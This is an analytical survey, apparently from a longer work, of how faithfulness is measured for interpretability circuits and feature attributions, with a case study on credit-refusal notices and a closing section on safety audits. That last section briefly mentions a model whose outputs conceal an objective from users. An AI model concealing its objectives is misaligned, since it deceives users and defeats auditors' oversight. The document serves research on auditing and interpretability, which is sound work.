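As in the earlier both-words and either-word classifiers, removing one input disables the "and" gate, while keeping one input preserves the "or" gate. No three-component circuit gets both scores right.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and computes two scores from the curve of faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size and another's have 0.9, the first method scores better on the ratio (1.2 against 0.9) and the second scores better on the distance (0.1 against 0.2).

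Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit omits components that work against the right answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the two heads of this kind from their circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. These heads can be left out of an explanation of what makes the model succeed, but they are needed to explain how the model works, including its mistakes.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit with six standard checks, including faithfulness, stability when the data are resampled, and comparison with random circuits. The six checks do not include the original completeness and minimality tests, and none of them measures what the model can still do after the circuit is removed.

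### Statistical tests of published circuits

How small does a gap have to be to count as small? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such judgements with statistical tests of three properties:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the model as the model is to outperform the circuit.
- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
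- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit changes its score more than removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit for comparison.

They applied these tests to two hand-built circuits and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The discovered circuits are the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences, a greater-than circuit that chooses a later year in phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19", and a docstring circuit that completes variable names in program documentation.

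| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit can therefore approximate the model closely and still fail, for example by scoring 0.01 below it on every input. A circuit that scores 3 above the model on half the inputs and 3 below on the other half passes. For the equivalence and independence tests, a pass means only that the test found no significant violation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss one.

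Their minimality test is also stricter than the original criterion, because it removes a connection only while the rest of the circuit is intact. In the finder-and-mover example, a circuit that includes the backup would fail, since removing the backup alone changes nothing. Under Wang and colleagues' criterion, the backup belongs in the circuit because it matters once the main mover is removed. Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about 50% in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Some of those connections may be unnecessary, but others may be backups that a complete circuit should contain.

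The circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

Ablating the indirect-object or greater-than circuit hurt performance more than ablating the whole model, though only with one of the two ablation methods tried. This casts doubt on using the damage from ablating a circuit to measure its completeness. The newer completeness score assigns zero to the fully ablated model, so it can be negative in such cases, and a negative score has no clear meaning.

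### One correct circuit or many?

A network can contain many circuits that perform the same task, though researchers often write of "the" circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested every possible circuit in some very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive or of two inputs, and 85 of its circuits reproduced its answers perfectly.

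They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A circuit can compute exclusive or as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which are different algorithms. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its neurons' activity. None of the further networks trained on simple logic gates had exactly one interpretation. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000, while training a network on several functions at once reduced it.

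These counts partly reflect a lenient test, because a circuit only had to give the right answers when run alone. If a network has two redundant pathways, each counts as a perfect circuit under this test, whereas the original completeness criterion would reject both and require their union. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the variation in discovered circuits between runs to incompleteness. But requiring completeness wouldn't determine which logic gates the neurons of a given circuit compute, so most of the problem would remain.

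Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks may not be representative. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits using common words, rare words and words of intermediate frequency, with three runs per condition.

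The circuits contained different connections, but connections specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method found circuits that worked differently. They conclude that the 75 circuits give no reliable evidence that the models use different computations for common and rare words.

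So a different list of connections is poor evidence of a different mechanism. The shared core suggests that repeated runs can identify a stable part of a circuit, even if no single run finds the only valid circuit. But that stable part doesn't identify the algorithm, because even a single circuit in the exclusive-or network had many interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether uniqueness is needed. If people only want to predict or control the model, any circuit that lets them do so may be good enough. But someone who claims that the model uses a particular algorithm has to give a reason for rejecting the others.

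### Stricter standards

Causal abstraction, a framework from Geiger and colleagues, tests a proposed algorithm as well as its location in the network. The tester pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. They then replace that part's activity with its activity from a run on another input, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which they do. In the indirect-object task, if the variable is "which name is repeated", changing it from John to Mary should change the answer from Mary to John. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, copying the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles. The average logit difference changed sign, from 3.55 to −3.16, as the proposed algorithm predicts.

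Perfect accuracy still doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their exclusive-or network and found 159 perfect matches between algorithm and neurons, including some for each algorithm. Makelov and colleagues object that copying activity can switch on pathways that are dormant in normal use, making the network give the predicted output for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation can still help predict and control the model. Their reply defends the explanation's usefulness rather than its faithfulness to the normal computation.

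Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what information each part of the network uses. It replaces each part's activity with activity from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks whether the network still performs as well. If a pathway supposedly carries only the repeated name, for example, its activity can come from any sentence that repeats the same name. The method treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test impractical. In GPT-2 small, a path can skip each of the 12 attention layers or pass through one of its 12 heads, and can use or skip each of the 12 processing layers in between. That gives 26¹² paths, or nearly 10¹⁷, before counting word positions. A hypothesis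 that every part uses every detail of the input also passes trivially, because it allows no replacements.

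## How ablation and data change which circuit looks faithful

To score a circuit's faithfulness, researchers have to run it without the rest of the model, which they can do in many ways. Miller and colleagues list six choices that every test requires. The last column of this table gives the choices behind the 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported for their indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

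| Choice | Options | Indirect-object test |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, attention heads, neurons or learned features | Attention heads |
| Unit of ablation | Whole components, single connections, or full paths from input to output | Whole components |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another input (resampling) | Average |
| Word positions | All positions alike, or the positions named in the circuit's description | Named positions |
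| Direction | Disrupt a run on the original input, or restore a run on an altered one | Disrupt |
| Place | Inside the circuit, or everywhere else | Everywhere else |

Seven earlier studies of circuits used seven different combinations of these choices.

Some combinations of ablation and data look equivalent but test different things. For example, to check that a circuit is enough for a task, a tester can run the model on the original sentence and disrupt everything outside the circuit, or run it on an altered sentence and restore the original signals inside the circuit. But a component's restored output also reaches later components along connections that are not in the circuit, so a circuit that lacks a necessary connection could pass the second test and fail the first.

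### One circuit, many scores

In 2024, Miller and colleagues rescored the indirect-object circuit while varying these choices. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave substantially higher scores, and the median was well above 100% at the word positions named in the circuit's description, even though that version of the test matches the description most closely. Replacing signals with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, lowered the scores, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads. Treating all word positions alike also lowered the scores.

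Scores also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages and were higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first.

Even the order of two arithmetic steps changed the result. Write d_M(x) for the model's logit difference on sentence x and d_C(x) for the circuit's. One can average first and then divide, as Wang and colleagues did, or divide first and then average:

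$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M(x)]} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_C(x)}{d_M(x)}\right]$$

Suppose the model's differences on two sentences are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging the differences before dividing the circuit's by the model's gives 2.5/2.75, or 91%. Dividing first gives 80% and 200% for the two sentences, which average to 140%. Miller and colleagues likewise got substantially higher percentages for the real circuit when they divided first. A few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's difference was close to zero on those sentences.

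The middle half of the scores, which excludes those outliers, still spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Some of the six choices follow from how the circuit is described. If the description lists connections, the test should ablate connections, and if it names word positions, the test should use them. Miller and colleagues find no clearly correct answer for the other choices. The 87% figure therefore depends on both the circuit and how it was tested.

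### Components or connections

The unit of ablation can change how much of the model a test keeps. Suppose a circuit contains one outgoing connection from each of ten components, and each component has 50 outgoing connections in the full model. A test that ablates individual connections keeps only the circuit's ten. A test that keeps all of those components' outputs keeps 500 connections, 490 of which are not in the circuit.

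Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on Pythia models performing a sequence-copying task. Keeping all the outgoing connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which can hide what a set of connections can't do. In the largest model, the connections shared by the circuits from all five input conditions recovered only about 14% of the full circuits' accuracy when run alone. But across the five models, these shared connections touched 48% to 91% of the circuits' components, so a component-level test would restore many of the connections the set leaves out.

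The component-level test gave higher scores here but lower scores for the indirect-object circuit, possibly because the two cases were scored with different metrics. Extra connections can raise accuracy by supplying missing information, but they can also reduce a logit difference by carrying signals that work against the right answer.

### The replacement value helps define the task

Miller and colleagues tested whether such differences matter for finding circuits by using models whose workings they knew. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, which executes the program exactly. One such program outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

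In this model, one connection from the input to an attention head supplies only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces that signal with an identical one and the output doesn't change. Setting the signal to zero removes it, so the calculation fails. The connection therefore belongs in the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

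In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the reference for testing three automatic discovery methods, all of which relied on resampling or an approximation of it. The methods appeared to miss part of the circuit, but the apparent errors came from a mismatch between the reference and the methods. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the reference and adapted two of the methods to select connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

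The same choice arises in GPT-2. The averages that Wang and colleagues used keep the information that a name should come next, while zeros remove it. Zeros are therefore the better choice if the circuit is meant to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and averages if it is only meant to show how the model picks between the two names.

The replacement value also changes which score indicates failure. A circuit in a Pythia model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing every signal in the model with averages gives an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing them with signals from a prompt about an athlete who plays a different sport gives 0%, because the model now receives evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% in this second test. The researchers who proposed it wanted to locate where recall happens and did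 not claim to have the full circuit, so the result doesn't refute them.

### Comparing circuits of the same size

A tester could accept that scores vary with the ablation and still hope that better circuits get better scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits with the same number of parts. They gave each circuit C two scores:

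$$F(C) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in V}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big] \qquad\quad Q(C) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in T}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\hat y_C(x) = \hat y_M(x)\}\big]$$

The faithfulness score is computed on 100 validation prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's, and it is zero when they are equal. The agreement rate is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model, computed on 100 separate test prompts. Higher faithfulness scores and agreement rates are better. The tester can use resampling, mean or zero ablation for the faithfulness score, but the agreement rate always uses resampling. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower agreement rate has the higher faithfulness score.

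Geng and colleagues first made circuits by editing published ones, swapping between one part and 75% of the parts for others from outside the circuit. The tasks were the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks, plus one in which GPT-2 small completes acronyms. They then ran four automatic discovery methods on the same tasks. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients, EAP-IG does so with integrated gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. These are the shares of pairs that F misranked:

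| Circuits compared | F with resampling | F with averages | F with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited, greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited, docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited, acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Discovered by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Discovered by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Discovered by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
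| Discovered by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

On the greater-than task, F with zeros ranked pairs no better than a coin toss, which would misrank about half of them. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit with the higher F had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average. With resampling, other faithfulness scores had error rates similar to F's. Across all the discovered pairs, F misranked 18.0%, a score based on logit differences misranked 16.4%, and one based on probability differences misranked 17.6%.

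Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to "context distortion". Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements. For example, suppose a component passes on the right answer only while it receives a steady signal of 1 from outside the circuit. Resampling leaves the signal at 1, so the circuit works. Zero ablation shuts the component down, so a cruder circuit that is right 70% of the time without the signal scores better. But one could also argue that the source of the signal belongs in the circuit, as the position signal did in the compiled model's circuit under zero ablation, and that the zeros exposed its absence.

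### Two metrics or one mistake?

Q also comes from running the circuit with replaced signals, and doesn't measure how the circuit behaves inside the intact model. Each misranked pair is therefore a case in which two ablation metrics disagree, although the term "misranking" implies that Q gives the right order.

With resampling, F and Q use the same kind of ablation and differ only in their prompts and in what they compare. This example, with "Mary" and "John" as the only possible answers, shows how they can conflict:

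| | Model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary", first sentence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "Mary", second sentence | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Average KL divergence | – | 0.005 | 0.116 |
| Answers that match the model's | – | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Circuit A reproduces the model's probabilities much more closely, but a small error on the second sentence changes its answer. F ranks A first and Q ranks B first. A suits a researcher who wants to know how confident the model is, and B suits one who only wants to predict its answers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores can differ in this way.

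Many of the disagreements were also tiny. When F used resampling, the median loss of Q among the misranked pairs of discovered circuits was 0.67 percentage points. Each test prompt was run with replacements from three other prompts, giving 300 answers on most of these tasks, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Another set of test prompts could easily reverse it. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more. The range of 13.2% to 24.4% is weak evidence that faithfulness scores lead researchers to much worse circuits, at least when they use resampling.

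The losses are larger with zeros, but in those results F and Q use different replacement values. If Q had used zeros too, some of the same circuits might have swapped ranks. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on the greater-than task confirms that the replacement value can change which circuit looks best, but it doesn't by itself show that resampling gives the right answer.

Models with known circuits provide some independent support for Q. Geng and colleagues used ten from InterpBench, a benchmark of small, partly artificial transformers with specified circuits. The known circuits had a Q between 97% and 100%, and Q generally fell as the researchers replaced more of their parts. For one model, F with zeros ranked the edited circuit above the known one in 72% of comparisons, even though the edited circuits in those cases had a Q about 61 points lower on average. Because the correct circuit is known,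 these rankings are a reason to distrust the zeros. F with resampling ranked the edited circuit higher in at most 9.3% of comparisons for any of the ten models, with an average loss in Q below 0.4 points.

Even a known circuit must be converted into a form that the test can use. InterpBench specifies which components belong to a circuit, while the test keeps or removes connections. For one model, the specification lists 30 connections, but Geng and colleagues had to keep 587 to reproduce what the listed components do. They left out another model because they found no conversion that worked.

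The published circuits are less reliable reference points. The indirect-object circuit had a Q of 99%, although Wang and colleagues had measured its faithfulness as 87% using logit difference. The docstring circuit agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, and three of the four discovery methods found circuits that did slightly better on average.

### Restoring the original signals

To test the context-distortion explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that F misranked on both the validation and the test prompts, with a difference in Q of at least 0.5 points. They then put some of the intact model's signals back outside the circuits:

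1. Group the excluded connections by the component that receives them.
2. Restore a random 80% of the groups and check on the validation prompts whether F now ranks the circuit with the higher Q first. Try ten random selections.
3. Repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, choosing them from within a selection that worked where possible.
4. Check every successful selection on the test prompts.

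In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups, typically a single group, was enough to reverse it. The ranking was reversed in 49 of the 50 cases in which F had used resampling, so signals from real prompts can also affect the ranking.

This shows that the signals outside a circuit can determine which of two circuits scores higher. It is weaker evidence that distorted signals caused the original mistakes, because the search had many chances to succeed. Suppose restoring signals changed the scores arbitrarily, and each selection had a 22% chance of reversing a ranking. Ten independent attempts would then succeed at least once about 92% of the time, which is the share of cases reversed at the 80% level. The check on the test prompts rules out reversals that hold only on the validation prompts, but not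 arbitrary reversals that hold across prompts.

Running the same search on pairs that F had ranked correctly would help separate these explanations. If restoring signals reversed those rankings just as often, that would show that close rankings are easily reversed, not that the original signals correct them. Geng and colleagues did not run matched controls. They note that restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself, so they use restoration for diagnosis and don't propose it as a better faithfulness score.

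### The prompts define the task too

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging each connection's importance over a set of prompts. This assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, broke the assumption on purpose by mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. For Llama-3.1-8B, they kept the top 5% of connections and measured faithfulness on the usual scale, where 1 is ideal:

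| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. Almost all of its connections are in at least one of the single-task circuits: 28% are in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on a set of prompts is therefore no evidence that the model uses a single mechanism for all of them.

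Faithfulness can also vary between prompts for the same task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit from one variant stayed faithful on another. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models, and circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In a Qwen model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

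The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms within a task. The 86 one-way cases are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. Makou and colleagues also found uneven transfer when they changed only how common the words were. In their largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute this to size, since the circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. Size can't explain the one-way transfers between task variants, because Rai and colleagues kept the same share of connections in every circuit.

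Word frequency explains little of the difference between these circuits, though. In the same model, Makou and colleagues found that two circuits from different samples of equally common words shared 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from words of different frequency. So most of the variation came from repeating the search on new prompts.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts for which similar connections have high attributions, then finding a separate circuit for each group. This grouping separated different tasks completely and largely separated the two variants in each of the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The grouping also relies on the attributions being faithful for each prompt, so errors in them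 could create false groups or hide real ones.

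## What a claim that a method is reliable has to establish

A common argument for an explanation method is that it scores highest on a faithfulness metric and is therefore reliable. The conclusion follows only with the help of five premises that usually go unstated:

1. The metric tests the claim that users read into the explanation.
2. The metric's baseline and neighbourhood fit the use.
3. The ranking of methods carries over to other models and data.
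4. An average score speaks for the single case.
5. Nobody tuned the method or the model to the metric.

### The claim and the comparison

A lender might turn an attribution into the message "your card balances are too high". The applicant will probably conclude that paying off the cards would help. The lender may have chosen the attribution method for its low infidelity under small random changes, which means that the attribution scores accurately predict how those changes affect the model's output. But the message leaves out the scores, and paying off a card is a much larger change than the ones tested.

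A good defence of an imprecise claim is that the same method scores best under every plausible reading of it. LIME came close to this in *ERASER*, where it led on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of seven datasets. This defence isn't available in the four-feature example, because no method can score best under every reading there.

Baselines raise a similar problem, since changing the baseline can change how the methods rank. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions ought to depend on the baseline, because attributions computed with different baselines answer different questions. They object only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one correct attribution. Their argument works if the application determines the question, as it can when explaining a loan rejection to a borrower, but it doesn't help researchers decide whether to fill the missing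 part of a photograph with grey or a blur.

### From the benchmark to the case at hand

In Duan and colleagues' tests, the ranking of methods often changed with the network. Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over within one type of data, but Sarpong and Commey warn against assuming that they carry over between types. It is best not to rely on rankings carrying over at all. Most removal tests only require running the model, so a lender can repeat the comparison on its own model and applications, and again after each update. The results are evidence about that model, but they don't show that the method is reliable in general.

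Averages can hide failures that matter to the people affected. Suppose method A has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 on 90 applications and 0 on another ten, while method B has 0.75 on all 100. A has the higher average, 0.81, although its explanations are useless for ten applicants. A lender that has to pick one method in advance may still reasonably use the average. It could also score each explanation separately, but Tomsett and colleagues found metrics unreliable on individual images, and ROAR gives no score for a single input.

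The lender learns more by setting a minimum standard and counting the applications that fail it. If 459 randomly chosen applications all meet the standard, the lender can be 99% confident that at least 99% of similar applications do. Havasi and colleagues used the same calculation for their boxes.

### Tuning to the metric

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both metrics run a classifier on incomplete texts, which are easy to tell from complete ones. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the kind of text and, for incomplete texts, the class that the classifier had predicted for the original. They then wrapped the classifier in three rules:

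- If the text is complete, return the classifier's usual output.
- If only the highlighted words remain, give the predicted class a probability of 1.
- If the highlighted words are missing, give the predicted class a probability of 0.

For example, a classifier might give "positive" a probability of 0.7 on a full review and 0.4 without the highlighted words, which is a comprehensiveness of 0.3. The wrapper changes the 0.4 to 0, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest value possible for that review. These are the 2023 results on film reviews, with low sufficiency counted as good:

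| Highlighted words chosen by | Comprehensiveness, before and after | Sufficiency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18, 0.89 | 0.11, 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26, 0.83 | 0.08, 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38, 0.82 | 0.01, 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.01, 0.65 | 0.06, −0.12 |

The wrapped classifier classified complete reviews as well as before, and the explanations did not improve. Yet random highlights scored better on comprehensiveness with the wrapper than LIME's highlights did without it. Sufficiency hardly changed for the three real methods, because the original classifier was already confident when it saw only the highlighted words. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, sufficiency improved by 0.20 on average.

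The wrapper changes the model, and deleting the highlighted words does destroy the wrapped model's prediction, so the score is correct for that model. The trick also can't affect comparisons of explanation methods on a fixed model. But it can undermine a developer's claim that a new model is easier to explain because its scores are higher. Fixing the model also doesn't stop someone from searching for the explanation with the best score.

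EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, also failed. Such an explanation might highlight a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and measures how often it finds the right label from the highlighted words alone. Hsia and colleagues tested it with highlights that used nothing from the classifier except its prediction. They highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time and the classifier 92.5%, a gap just small enough for the highlights to pass.

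Training a model on masked text, as Madsen and colleagues do, should make an honestly built model's scores less distorted. It doesn't prevent deliberate tuning, because the wrapper's detector is also trained on the incomplete texts that the metrics use. The wrapped model would arguably meet Madsen and colleagues' condition that training prepare a model for the test's interventions. Testers can make tuning harder by withholding some tests until the model and the explanation method are final.

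### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the "principal reasons" or say that the applicant can ask for them. Shanklin and colleagues use this duty to test whether a real setting can determine how to measure faithfulness. The official interpretation requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it prescribes no method for selecting them. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on applying the duty to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

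*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which factors a credit notice names. They compare the declined applicant with an approved reference applicant and use the Shapley rule to divide the difference in their log-odds of default among the factors. In the Shapley formula, v(S) is the log-odds for an applicant with the declined applicant's values on the factors in S and the approved applicant's values on the rest. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is the same as choosing the notice with the best score on a version of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore always ranks first on that metric, but this is not evidence that the metric suits a credit notice.

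There are good reasons to choose a reference applicant who only just qualified. A notice explains why the lender declined an application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. One of the regulator's example methods also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow this choice, but in their illustration they set each predictor to its 75th percentile. That reference has a default probability of 1.6%, while the cut-off is 25% and the declined applicant has 29.4%. In log-odds, the declined applicant is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the cut-off, so the applicant needed to close only about 7% of the difference that the notice explains.

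Choosing a reference near the cut-off isn't enough to determine the main reason an applicant was declined, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) show with simulated data in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. Their declined applicant has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53% of their revolving credit. For this same applicant and model, the main reason is delinquency when the reference is a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, but revolving credit when it is people who narrowly passed and had more similar delinquency histories.

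Nair and colleagues group closely related features, partly because treating them separately can create unrealistic combinations. In their second example, the two features with the largest individual contributions are the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue and the total amount overdue. Grouping the late-payment measures moves credit age into second place, so a notice with two reasons would mention credit age only if the bank groups the features.

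Shanklin and colleagues find that the setting does not determine the choice when features interact. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization (the share of available credit in use) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 evenly, giving each feature 2, so a two-reason notice names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting utilization alone would remove the whole 4. If the utilization figure in the applicant's file is wrong, the notice gives them no reason to check it.

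Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has its own fault, which appears when the applicant corrects both named factors:

| How the lender picks two reasons | Reasons named | Fall in log-odds if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley shares | Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effects of correcting one factor | Credit history, utilization | 4 |
| Largest effect of correcting a pair | Delinquency, utilization | 7 |

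The last rule is comprehensiveness with the approved applicant's values as the baseline, and replacing utilization with credit history would give the same result. This rule suits applicants who can change two things at once. Someone looking for a single error in their file may do better with the second rule. But if either a short history or high utilization were enough to add the full 4, correcting only one would change nothing, and the second rule would score both at zero. The law requires the actual principal reasons but doesn't specify how to rank factors that act together.

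### Three responses to the disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators should choose a metric based on how the explanation will be used. The credit case supports this, since the intended use rules out some reference applicants that the mathematics allows. But a lender with several defensible options could pick the one that produces the most convenient reasons. Committing to a metric and a reference before seeing the results would limit this, though it wouldn't make the choice correct.

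Hsia and colleagues still hope for a sound formal measure. They point to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result, which researchers arrived at after criticising many earlier definitions of privacy. This is a fair argument against giving up early. But no single score can replace separate answers about what a prediction needs and what is enough for it, as the either-word classifier showed. Searching for one sound measure per claim is more promising, and is compatible with choosing measures by use.

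The third response is to give up general faithfulness scores and test whether explanations help people with a task. Sarpong and Commey say that studies of experts doing their real work are rare but often the most relevant to decisions. Such studies can also show that an accurate explanation is useless, but they are expensive and usually too small to detect modest differences.

Usefulness also can't replace accuracy in the credit case. Suppose a lender rejects someone because of their sex and sends a notice advising them to pay off card debt. The advice may help with their next application. But lawmakers also intended these notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and this notice hides the real one. A study in which investigators tried to detect discrimination would expose the problem, while a study of applicants' later success might not. The third response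 therefore also depends on identifying the right use. Choosing by use is the best supported of the three, if a sound measure of the relevant claim exists.

### A reporting checklist

Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report their choices together with the reasons for them. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist for studies that use attributions, which covers the choices in detail. It has ten items in three groups:

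| Group | What the study should state |
|---|---|
| Question | The model and the score it explains; what counts as a feature and how the display alters the values; the baseline |
| Method | What "absent" means or how inputs are perturbed; the path or sampling scheme; which axioms hold; approximation error and random seeds |
| Evidence | The result of a randomisation test; at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric; known failures that may apply |

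They call it a proposal, not an agreed standard. It would reveal many of the hidden choices in earlier comparisons. A reader could see, for instance, that two studies of SHAP used different baselines.

Their example of a completed checklist shows what a study can leave out and still comply. It concerns SHAP values for a model's predicted probability of default and reports an infidelity of 0.012 under small Gaussian noise. Infidelity is a squared error, so the typical error is the square root, about 0.11, or 11 percentage points of default probability. The checklist doesn't require a study to say whether an error of that size is acceptable or what users will conclude from the attributions. Small noise is a poor test if users want to know how an applicant differs from someone the lender approved.

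Because a single faithfulness metric is enough, researchers could compute several and report only the most favorable result, even though Sarpong and Commey advise reporting disagreements. No item covers whether the researchers used the reported metric to develop the method.

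## Consequences for safety audits that use interpretability

A safety auditor has to judge a whole model, whereas a credit notice explains one decision to one person. The auditor may use interpretability either to show that the model has a fault or to support a claim that it has none. The fault might be reliance on a forbidden cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, or an objective that the model's outputs conceal from users.

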